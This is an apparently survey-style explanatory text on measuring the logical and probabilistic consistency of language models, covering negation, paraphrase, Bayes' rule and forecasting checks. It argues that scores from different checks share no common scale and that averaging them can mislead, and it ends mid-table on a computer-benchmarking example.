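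Jang and colleagues tested 14 models after training each on the relevant task. The same model's failure rate could differ greatly between datasets. BERT-base failed 90.3% of negation cases in MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are equivalent, but only 15.9% in SNLI. They attribute the low SNLI figure to a shortcut. Almost 68% of SNLI training examples with a negation in the hypothesis are labelled contradiction, so a model can learn to associate the word "not" with that label. For transitivity, BERT-base failed 4.0% of cases in SNLI and 46.8% in WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The WiC figure is close to what guessing between two labels would give.

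People find at least some of these rules easy. Five volunteers, who answered 30 questions each, had a symmetry inconsistency of 0.7% on MRPC, while the models ranged from 3.7% to 14.5%. But people can be inconsistent too. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that about a tenth of the contradictions it tested with newer language models were not symmetric, and that human annotators did worse in an earlier study of another dataset.

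*Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) tests ChatGPT and GPT-4 on all the BECEL types except the additive one. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) uses three of the types but subtracts the score from 1, so that higher is better. A very consistent model that scores 0.1 in *BECEL* would therefore score 0.9 in the 2024 paper.

In 2022, larger models did not reliably score better, and on some rules they still don't. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) finds that in three model families, consistency on transitivity and implication often falls as models get larger, but cautions that this doesn't mean larger models reason worse overall.

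### Comparing an answer with the model's own verdict on it

Another check asks about one fact in two ways. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) have a model produce an answer, then ask the same model whether that answer is correct. They report the percentage of cases in which the two responses are consistent.

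In the simplest form of this check, a model that approves of everything scores 100%. The researchers prevented this in two ways. For some tasks, they asked the model for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and it then had to approve the answers meant to be correct and reject the others. For other tasks, they asked the model to choose between two options in random order. For instance, the model rewrote a sentence to make it funnier, then had to pick the funnier of the two versions. With either change, a model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50%.

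These changes also create new ways to fail the check. If a model is asked for a wrong answer, gives the right one by accident and then labels it right, the check counts an inconsistency, although the model has not contradicted itself about the facts. The check also counts one if the model is asked to make a text funnier and then honestly judges that its rewrite isn't.

GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 59.9%. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on factual questions but only 52.0% on a task where it had to write from the viewpoint of an assigned persona. GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% on the persona task, which explains its higher overall average. On the other four tasks, GPT-4 averaged 81.8% and GPT-3.5 averaged 79.0%. Alpaca's average includes a sixth task, about harmful questions, which the researchers left out for the GPT models because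 those models always gave the same stock reply.

Two later papers replaced the percentage with other measures. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) object that the percentage covers only the answers a model is most likely to give. For example, Gemma-2-2B agreed that poodles are mammals, although it was fairly unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". For each of a range of possible answers, they instead calculate the log-odds, or log(p / (1 − p)), that the model produces the answer and the log-odds that it approves the answer. The score is the correlation between the two, which for Gemma-2-2B was 0.76 on questions about categories and 0.58 on questions about synonyms. Because the 0.76 is a correlation, it can't be compared with GPT-4's 76% on the earlier measure.

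In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argued that the plain correlation is misleading too. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good model should approve both, but it would be odd if it named them equally often. They correct for this by using

log p(answer, when asked for a correct one) − log p(answer, when asked for an incorrect one).

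An answer that is merely common should be likely in both cases, so its frequency roughly cancels out. The correction relies on models being able to produce wrong answers on request, which the researchers acknowledge developers don't usually train them to do.

### Negation in 2026

Negation remains difficult for current models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50% of the problems with stacked negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y", compared with 84% in the next hardest category.

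*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent test using single negations. It compares answers to pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions come from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" inserted by written rules.

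This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether each negated question was grammatical, whether it was unambiguous and whether it negated the whole of the original statement. The researchers removed the 17% of pairs that failed any criterion, which left 105,048. Most of the removed pairs failed the last criterion, usually because of "never", which can add the meaning "at no time". Three of the researchers also labelled 240 examples. Their majority verdict matched the model's 85% of the time on the last criterion and more than 90% of the time on each of the other two.

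The scoring had three stages and used about half of the pairs. The first stage checked whether the model answered the original question correctly. The second checked whether the answer changed under negation, but only if the original answer was correct. If the answer changed, the third checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city.

| Model | Original answer correct | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
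|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |

The eight models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of the cases that reached the second stage. In the rest, they repeated an answer that the negated question rules out.

The second column of percentages is a conditional rate, and here too the denominator affects the ranking. Gemma 3-4B repeated its answer in 60.9% of the cases that counted, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. But Luna got more of the original questions right, so more of its answers counted. As a share of all pairs, the repeated answers come to roughly 20% for Gemma and 27% for Luna. (These figures are approximate because they multiply averages over the six benchmarks.)

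Models that repeat their answer after a "not" is added to the question don't seem to be simply treating the word as a slip, even though few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues found evidence of this inside Gemma 3-12B, where one component that helps to retrieve the original answer pays attention to words like "Spain". Negation reduced that attention from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated it. So the negation had an effect even when the model repeated itself, but it was too weak to change the answer. Models also repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer.

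The researchers then trained Gemma 3-12B to handle negation better and compared several methods on factual questions. Before training, the model changed 58.1% of its answers. Direct preference optimisation raised this to 100%, but only 42.8% of the new answers were of the right kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 96.8%, and every new answer was of the right kind, but about 92% of the model's answers were stock replies, one for each kind of question. The researchers' own method, which requires a larger correction when the model is more confident, reached 96.6% without either problem.

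## Checks on stated probabilities, each with its own formula

Checks on stated probabilities need a formula for the size of a violation, because a probability can break a rule by one percentage point or by fifty, while a yes-or-no answer either breaks it or doesn't. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts against four rules and gave each its own formula. Paleka and colleagues later called these metrics ad hoc.

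### The forecasting benchmark of 2023

The benchmark has 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. A variant may be a rewording, the opposite question or the same question about a later year, and each question forms one tuple with its variants. Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Their prompt included a worked example about whether China's emissions would peak before 2030. The reply in the example gives reasons on both sides, then a number on the last line.

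They ran every query three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, and used the median answer. If a model answers 30%, 30% and 90%, the median is 30%, so the 90% has no effect. The scores therefore describe a somewhat steadier forecaster than a user gets by asking once.

The **negation** check uses 175 questions from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions, each paired with its opposite. It excludes questions that would resolve before 2025, in case the models had seen the outcomes in training. In one pair, the questions are whether more than half of US senators will be women in 2035 and whether half or fewer will be. The score is the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1, or |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|.

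For **paraphrase**, GPT-4 wrote three rewordings of each of 104 Autocast questions, and the researchers removed faulty ones by hand. One tuple asks in four ways whether armed conflict between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. All four answers should be the same, and the score is the largest gap between any two:

max P(Aᵢ) − min P(Aᵢ).

Answers of 10%, 15%, 15% and 35% score 0.25, and so do answers of 10%, 10%, 35% and 35%, because the score depends only on the highest and lowest answers. Adding another wording can raise this score but never lower it, whereas it can raise or lower the pairwise agreement used in ParaRel.

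The **monotonicity** check asks for quantities instead of probabilities. It has 50 series of questions, each about the years 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some quantities can only move in one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre record cannot get slower. The score uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order they should have. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The score is

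(1 − ρ) / 2,

which turns a perfect match into 0 and a complete reversal into 1.

Suppose a model forecasts 12,000, 15,000, 14,999, 40,000 and 50,000 Everest climbers for the five years. The second and third forecasts are in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.05. Forecasting 30,000 for 2028 and 12,001 for 2032 would give the same score, even though the total would fall by 17,999 between those years instead of by one. Ties also cause problems. A forecast that the sprint record will be the same in 2025 and 2028 and then improve breaks no rule, but with the usual treatment of ties, ρ is about 0.97 and the score is 0.01 instead of 0. If all five forecasts are equal, ρ is undefined.

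For **Bayes' rule**, the researchers wrote 51 tuples of four questions, partly with GPT-4's help. Two of the questions ask for the probabilities of events A and B. The other two ask for P(A | B), the probability of A if B happens, and for P(B | A). In one tuple, A is a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and B is a Republican victory in the popular vote. The products P(A | B)P(B) and P(B | A)P(A) must match, because each is the probability that both events happen. The score is the square root of the gap:

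√|P(A | B)P(B) − P(B | A)P(A)|.

If a model puts P(A) at 50%, P(B) at 40%, P(B | A) at 70% and P(A | B) at 90%, then P(A) × P(B | A) is 0.35 and P(B) × P(A | B) is 0.36. The gap is 0.01 and the score is 0.1.

### What GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored

Fluri and colleagues reported the mean score for each check and the share of "strong" violations, meaning scores above 0.2. They used this cut-off for all four checks, although for Bayes' rule it corresponds to a gap of only 0.04 between the products. At temperature 0 the results were:

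| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, mean | GPT-3.5-turbo, above 0.2 | GPT-4, mean | GPT-4, above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.10 | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 0.21 | 30.8% | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 0.23 | 42.0% | 0.11 | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.28 | 68.6% | 0.25 | 58.8% |

These figures describe models from early 2023. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on three checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues concluded that more complex checks might keep exposing failures even in far more capable models. The best evidence for this in the table is the small improvement on Bayes' rule, because both models' figures come from the same formula. The higher rate of 58.8%, compared with 10.9%, is weaker evidence because the two rates come from different formulas.

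Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation scores came from mishandling the negation. It overlooked the word "not", or it reasoned correctly about the negated event and then stated the probability of the original one. A model that makes either mistake with a 10% forecast answers 10% to both questions and scores 0.8, while the same mistake with a 50% forecast scores 0. GPT-4 handled negation correctly on the benchmark, and a prompt telling it to work out the opposite question first lowered its negation score further.

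The mean score and the rate of strong violations can change in opposite directions. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 0 to 0.5, its rate of strong Bayes' rule violations rose from 58.8% to 74.5%, while its mean score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. The model therefore became less consistent by the first measure and more consistent by the second. The samples are also small. The monotonicity check used 50 series, so a single series changes the rate by two percentage points.

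Randomness could explain some violations, since these models could answer the same question differently even at temperature 0. The researchers repeated the paraphrase test with GPT-3.5-turbo, but asked each question four times in the same words instead of in four wordings. About 6% of the tuples then had a gap above 0.2, compared with about 30% in the original test, so randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. This result covers one model and one check. GPT-4 had far fewer strong paraphrase violations, so the same amount of randomness would have explained about half of them.

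Rounding had a smaller effect. Both models often answered in multiples of 5%, and Fluri and colleagues estimate that this could raise some scores by as much as 0.05 even if the underlying forecasts were consistent.

### Chess and legal decisions

The same paper applies consistency checks to chess programs and legal decisions, and these needed different scores again. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues scored the absolute difference between two ratings that ought to match, so this score can reach 2. They compared, for example:

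- a position with its mirror image, in which White and Black trade places,
- a board without pawns with rotated and reflected versions of it, which are equivalent because only pawns and castling give the board a direction,
- the ratings before and after a move when only one move was legal.

Ratings differed by more than 0.5 for 0.09% of the 200,000 rotated and reflected boards, and for less than 0.01% of the 400,000 mirrored positions. With a threshold of 0.05, the rates were 20.2% and 0.4%. The two checks are not equally demanding, because the researchers kept the largest difference from seven rotations and reflections of each board without pawns, but made only one comparison for each mirrored position. They also generated the boards without pawns at random, whereas the other positions came from games between strong players.

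The researchers then tested another program, Stockfish, and converted its ratings to the same range of −1 to 1. They warn that the two programs' scores still cannot be compared directly. Leela gives a rating of 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish gives a 1 whenever it estimates that a win is likely enough. This pushes Stockfish's ratings towards the ends of the scale and makes the differences between its ratings larger.

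The score for bail decisions is a count of violations. The researchers described 1,560 real suspects to GPT-3.5-turbo and asked whether each should get bail. They then altered each criminal record in ten ways, five worse and five better. They counted a suspect as a violation if a worse record led to a more favourable answer or a better record led to a less favourable one. At temperature 0, this happened for 78 suspects, or 5%. The count includes changes to or from "undecided", and the answer switched between yes and no for only 10 of the 78. One inconsistent answer among the ten variants was enough to count a suspect, so a test with more variants could have found more violations.

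A second legal test used a BERT model trained to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. The researchers reworded one fact in each case and checked whether the prediction changed. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions changed, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions did.

### Identities from probability theory

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, took their formulas from psychology. They combined several stated probabilities into sums that must equal zero. One of these sums is

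Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

and another is

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (for example, "rainy" and "cold"), and half were mostly about politics and the economy. For each pair, A and B, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for the probabilities of A, B, both, either, and each without the other. They then calculated eight identities, Z₁ to Z₈, and averaged each over the event pairs.

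None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones deviated less from zero. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, like Z₁, had averages closest to zero. Those with one extra plus sign, like Z₃, deviated more, and those with two extra deviated most. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in people.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, had explained the human pattern with a simple model of noisy memory. A person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, but misreads each case with probability d. On average, a true probability P then becomes

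(1 − 2d)P + d,

which is closer to 0.5 than P is. If d is 0.1, true probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58. These could be the three terms of Z₃, which is then 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10, exactly d. In Z₁ the errors cancel and leave zero. With two extra plus signs, as in

P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B),

the result is 0.20. One fault in the forecaster thus produces scores of 0, 0.10 and 0.20, depending on which identity the tester picks. The negation rule would miss the fault altogether, because the errors in P(A) and P(not A) cancel when the two are added.

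Zhu and Griffiths prefer a related explanation, in which a judgement combines N imagined samples with a prior belief centred on 0.5. The average judgement is

[N / (N + 2β)]P + β / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, this gives the same averages as d = 0.1. With no samples at all, every answer is 0.5, and identities with one and two extra plus signs come to 0.5 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not separate the two explanations, and they offer the link between language models and their preferred one as a conjecture.

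These scores keep their sign, unlike those in the forecasting benchmark. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with P(A) + P(not A) − 1, which is the negation score of Fluri and colleagues without the absolute value. If a model scores +0.3 on half of the pairs and −0.3 on the other half, its signed average is 0 and its average absolute score is 0.3. The signed average reveals a shared bias, but an average near zero doesn't show that the individual answers are coherent.

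Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, which is also how people's answers vary.

### Later work with separate scores

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still score each rule in its own way. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 uncertain claims and gave each a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. For negations, they report how often the two probabilities add up to a total more than 5, 10 or 15 percentage points away from 1. For the other two versions, they report how often the model puts the probabilities in the right order, so higher is better, unlike in the negation test. When asked directly, GPT-4o was off by more than 10 points on 59% of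 negations, and put 66% of the specific and 74% of the general versions in the right order.

The order must be strict, so a model that gives 70% to both a claim and its more specific version fails. Probability theory allows equal values here, but Freedman and Toni argue that the broader claims in their test always cover some real possibility that the more specific ones exclude. The negation and ordering tests also rank models differently. Google's Gemma missed by more than 10 points on 66% of negations and its successor, Gemma 2, did so on 83%, yet Gemma 2 did better on both ordering tests.

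Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, count a set of answers as a violation if it permits a Dutch book. They report separate violation rates for three rules: probabilities must add up correctly, a broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the rate exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Even a tiny inconsistency permits a Dutch book in principle, so these rates measure how often answers conflict but not by how much.

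The tolerance can matter even more when a test requires several rules to hold at once. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a case exactly coherent only if four inequalities all hold to within 10⁻⁸. No model met this standard in more than 0.206% of cases in any domain. The combined figure does not show that most of the failures came from two of the four inequalities.

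In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) show how one bias can produce different scores in a current system. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and compared it with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, they asked the models about the label itself, its negation, and the other two labels together. They also asked the models to choose among all three. Qwen's scores below use the probability that its first word would be "yes" or, for the choice question, the letter of the label.

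| What must hold | How they score it | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label and its negation add up to 1 | Distance from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| The three labels add up to 1 | Distance from 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| A label is no likelier than a broader statement | Size of the excess, or 0 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Separate and multiple-choice questions agree | Gap between the two | 0.091 | 0.131 |

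Jev's score is twice as bad with three labels as with a label and its negation because the three-label sum counts the same bias more often, as with the identities of Zhu and Griffiths. Li and colleagues traced most of both scores to this bias. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380, when the average has to be one third. The excess of 0.047 enters the negation sum once and the three-label sum three times, which adds 0.141 (3 × 0.047) to the three-label sum.

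The comparison between Qwen and Jev also depended on whether the score was a mean or a rate. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities as numbers, it made fewer but larger errors than Jev. Its mean negation score was 0.122, nearly twice Jev's, but it missed by more than 0.1 on 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeated a study in which people judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in several states before the 2020 election. GPT-5, playing 553 of the original participants, followed the negation rule almost perfectly, but it still sometimes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. GPT-5 came out years after the vote and may have known the results, which would make it easier to give probabilities that add up to 1.

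Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found a similar contrast in seven models from 2026. Their probabilities for a full set of alternatives added up to 1 almost exactly, but several models failed a more demanding check. In one item, the model reads news reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the past accuracy of the sources. It then states the probability of closure directly, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy

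0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The score is the difference in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), between the model's direct answer and the sum implied by its other answers. If the other answers are correct but the model directly states 0.35 instead of 0.307, the score is about 0.20. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Under the negation formula of Fluri and colleagues, the second move would count 17 times as much as the first. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest average score, 0.08, or a gap of about 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the highest, 0.37.

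Potash also asked some items in three wordings to separate steady contradictions from answers that shift with the phrasing. The method averages the signed scores over the three wordings and corrects for the remaining noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average score of 0.26, but the part that persisted across wordings was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is uncertain, although only Gemini's figure is clearly above zero. Potash subtracts sensitivity to wording as noise, whereas the 2023 paraphrase check counts it as the violation.

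## Why scores from different checks share no scale, and what averaging them does

The four forecasting scores that Fluri and colleagues used in 2023 all run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counts as a strong violation on each. On every check, 0 means no violation and 1 means the worst possible one, but what a score in between means depends on the check's formula. The calculations below use the paper's formulas and published results but do not appear in the paper.

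### What a score of 0.2 means on each check

On the negation check, a score of 0.2 means that the model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 120% or 80%. On the Bayes' rule check, the score is the square root of the gap between two products, so a gap of 0.04 gives the same score. The size of the error that produces this gap depends on how likely the model thinks event A is. If it gives A a 50% chance, an error of 8 percentage points in P(B | A) moves the product P(B | A)P(A) by 0.04. If it gives A a 10% chance, the error has to be 40 points.

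As the Everest forecasts showed, the monotonicity score does not depend on how much the values change in a reversal. For five different forecasts, it equals the sum of d² divided by 40, where d is the number of places between a forecast's rank and its proper rank. Swapping two neighbouring ranks therefore always scores (1 + 1)/40 = 0.05. Swapping ranks two places apart scores (4 + 4)/40 = 0.2, which is not above the threshold for a strong violation. A model could therefore forecast 100-metre records of 9.40, 9.50, 9.55, 9.35 and 9.30 seconds for the five years without a strong violation, even though the record gets slower until 2032.

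The paraphrase score is the largest gap among four answers, and four answers usually spread further apart than two. The negation score depends on only two answers. If the answers differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, the paraphrase score averages about 2.06 standard deviations and the negation score about 1.13.

To compare three of the checks directly, suppose the right answer to every question is 50% and a model misses each one by random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It has exactly the same fault on every question, but its scores would be (own calculation):

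| Check | Mean score | Share above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.11 | 16% |
| Paraphrase, four wordings | 0.21 | 49% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.26 | 69% |

This table leaves out the monotonicity check because the model answers it with quantities, and how much noise affects their order depends on how fast the quantity is changing.

By the same reasoning, the formulas alone could produce a difference as large as the one between GPT-4's strong violation rates on negation (10.9%) and Bayes' rule (58.8%). Noise of 8.8 points would produce the 10.9% on negation, and the same noise would produce about 38% on paraphrase and 65% on Bayes' rule. GPT-4 therefore did slightly better on Bayes' rule than expected from its negation result, and much better on paraphrase, where its rate was 12.5%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 handled Bayes' rule well, because real errors are not independent or normally distributed,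 and real forecasts are not all near 50%.

### The two objections of Paleka and colleagues

Paleka and colleagues made two objections to these scores, one of which concerns violations of the same rule. They point out that most of the formulas are linear, so the negation check gives the answers (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) the same score of 0.1, because their sums, 1.10 and 0.90, are both 0.1 away from 1. They call this counterintuitive in many applications.

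An insurer would probably agree. If an event has an 89% chance, its opposite has an 11% chance, but the model gives that opposite only 1%. An insurer who relied on the 1% would charge an eleventh of the premium needed to cover the risk. In the first pair, an insurer who relied on 60% when the true chance was 50% would overcharge by a fifth.

But the objection depends on how one penalises forecasts. Under the squared penalty behind the Brier score, the two pairs are equally bad. Moving (0.5, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.55) lowers the total penalty by 0.005 whether or not the event happens, and so does moving (0.89, 0.01) to (0.94, 0.06). A logarithmic penalty makes the second pair much worse, because it grows without limit as the probability given to an event that happens approaches zero. The second pair also scores worse on the measures that Paleka and colleagues propose. So the linear score can be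 justified for some purposes, but Fluri and colleagues did not give one.

The other objection is that it is unclear how to compare or combine scores from different checks. Fluri and colleagues never averaged theirs, so this isn't a mistake in their results, but it limits how others can use them.

### Two chess programs on the same range

Two systems' scores may not share a range even when both take the same check, as Fluri and colleagues found with the chess programs Leela and Stockfish. Stockfish rates positions in hundredths of a pawn, so a drop from 200 to −200 is as large as a rise from 200 to 600, although the drop turns a likely win into a likely loss and the rise leaves a win likely. They therefore converted Stockfish's ratings to Leela's range. They also adjusted how far Stockfish searches until the two programs played about equally well.

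The differences in Leela's and Stockfish's ratings weren't comparable, because Stockfish more readily rates a position as a certain win. When boards were rotated or reflected, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of them and those of Stockfish's newer version on 7.5%, so Leela looks less consistent. The ranking reverses at a threshold of 0.5, which Leela exceeded on 0.09% of the boards and Stockfish on 1.8%. Fluri and colleagues attribute Stockfish's extra extreme failures at least partly to the way it spreads its ratings over the range.

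### A prompt that helped on one check

A prompting experiment in the same paper shows most clearly why having no common scale is a problem. Testers can run only a limited number of checks, so Fluri and colleagues wanted to know whether making a model more consistent on one check also makes it more consistent on others. They tried two new prompts on the three checks that use probabilities.

The negation prompt told the model to write down the opposite question first and to make sure that its answers to the two questions added up to 1. The paraphrase prompt told it to restate the question in a short standard form and answer that instead, in the hope that every wording would lead to the same standard question. GPT-4's mean scores at temperature 0 were:

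| Prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Negation prompt | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Paraphrase prompt | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The negation prompt reduced strong violations on the negation check from 10.9% to 2.9%. Fluri and colleagues considered the result on the paraphrase check slightly worse and the result on the Bayes' rule check not significantly different. They took this as slight evidence that a gain on one check doesn't necessarily make a model more consistent in general. The paraphrase prompt didn't clearly help even on the paraphrase check. The model did not always arrive at the same standard question for different paraphrases, and they suspect that the instructions also confused it.

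Did the negation prompt make GPT-4 more or less consistent overall? Fluri and colleagues don't give an overall score, but there are several ordinary ways to calculate one. The geometric mean in this table is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and lower figures are better throughout (own calculation):

| Overall score | Original | Negation prompt | Paraphrase prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
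| Arithmetic mean of the three checks | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| Geometric mean of the three checks | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.166 |
| Arithmetic mean over all 330 tuples | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.152 |
| Worst of the three checks | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The negation prompt made GPT-4 less consistent according to the first and last rows and more consistent according to the other two. Lower scores mean more consistency. The arithmetic mean adds absolute changes, so the rises of 0.04 on paraphrase and 0.03 on Bayes' rule outweigh the fall of 0.04 on negation. The geometric mean multiplies relative changes, so the 40% fall on negation outweighs the rises of 31% and 12% on the other two checks.

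The third row differs from the first because the checks have different numbers of tuples. Negation has 175 of the 330 tuples, paraphrase 104 and Bayes' rule 51, so averaging over tuples gives negation more than half the weight. The same thing happens with strong violations, whose total number fell from 62 to 58 while the average of the three checks' rates rose from 27.4% to 29.6%.

These differences are small, and the published scores have only two decimals, so rounding could account for the improvement in the geometric mean. At temperature 0.5, the arithmetic mean also improves slightly, from 0.153 to 0.150. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the prompt helped, but it shows that the answer can depend on how the scores are averaged. Larger changes can appear whichever of these choices is made. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the negation prompt improved all four overall scores, although its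 paraphrase score got worse.

### What an average assumes about weights

In an equally weighted average, an increase of 0.04 on one check exactly cancels a decrease of 0.04 on another. Whether a change improves the average therefore depends on the weights. The negation prompt improves GPT-4's weighted arithmetic mean if the negation check has more than about 47% of the total weight and the paraphrase and Bayes' rule checks split the rest equally.

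The choice of formula also acts as a weight, so giving every check equal weight in the mean does not ensure that each has equal influence. The definition of a violation score allows every negation score to be doubled, which would not change any comparison on that check. But doubling them would raise the arithmetic mean from 0.160 to 0.193 for the original prompt and from 0.170 to 0.190 for the negation prompt, so the negation prompt would now have the better mean.

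*Benchmark^2* (2026), which grades the quality of AI benchmarks, still combines measures with different ranges. One of its three measures is a rank correlation between −1 and 1, which the paper converts to the range from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The paper gives the converted score a weight of 0.3, the same as a second measure that already ran from 0 to 1. Because of the division, an increase of 0.1 in the correlation raises the total by 0.015, while the same increase in the second measure raises it by 0.03. Matching the ranges doesn't justify this difference, though there may be other good reasons for it.

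Benchmark researchers have made the same criticism of averages in general. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging implies that all task metrics are of the same kind. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) adds that a task with widely spread scores can dominate the average. Even when scores are on similar scales, progress may be easier on one task than on another, and the same effort then raises the average more if spent on the easier task.

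Zhang and Hardt also measured how much a task's unit can affect the overall ranking. Replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones shrinks the differences between models on that task but should leave their order unchanged, much as changing the task's unit would. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of random labelling that would disturb the overall ranking most. They could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, a leaderboard whose six tasks produce very different rankings, and 11% on GLUE, whose nine tasks produce mostly similar ones. These searches allowed nearly all of a task's labels to be random, which almost removes the task. When at least half of the labels had to stay correct, they still reversed 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM.

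Averaging scores across tasks is safest when the models rank in the same order on each task. The prompting experiment suggests that consistency checks can produce different rankings, since the same prompt helped GPT-4 on one check and seems to have hurt it on another.

The type of mean often makes little difference. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, combines three category scores with the harmonic mean, which heavily penalises a single weak category. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean barely changed the ranking of 26 models, and none moved more than three places. Comparing a model with a slightly altered version of itself, as in the prompting experiment, is a harder case because the overall scores are so close.

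### Choosing a mean by what the total stands for

Computer engineers had this argument in the 1980s over how to summarise a computer's speed on several programs in one number. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions when each result is a ratio to a reference computer's, and recommended the geometric mean. Smith replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that the geometric mean is consistent whichever computer is the reference, but "consistently wrong".

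Smith's example has three computers and two programs, each with 100 million operations. Speeds are in millions of operations per second:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first program | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Time for the second program | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
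| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

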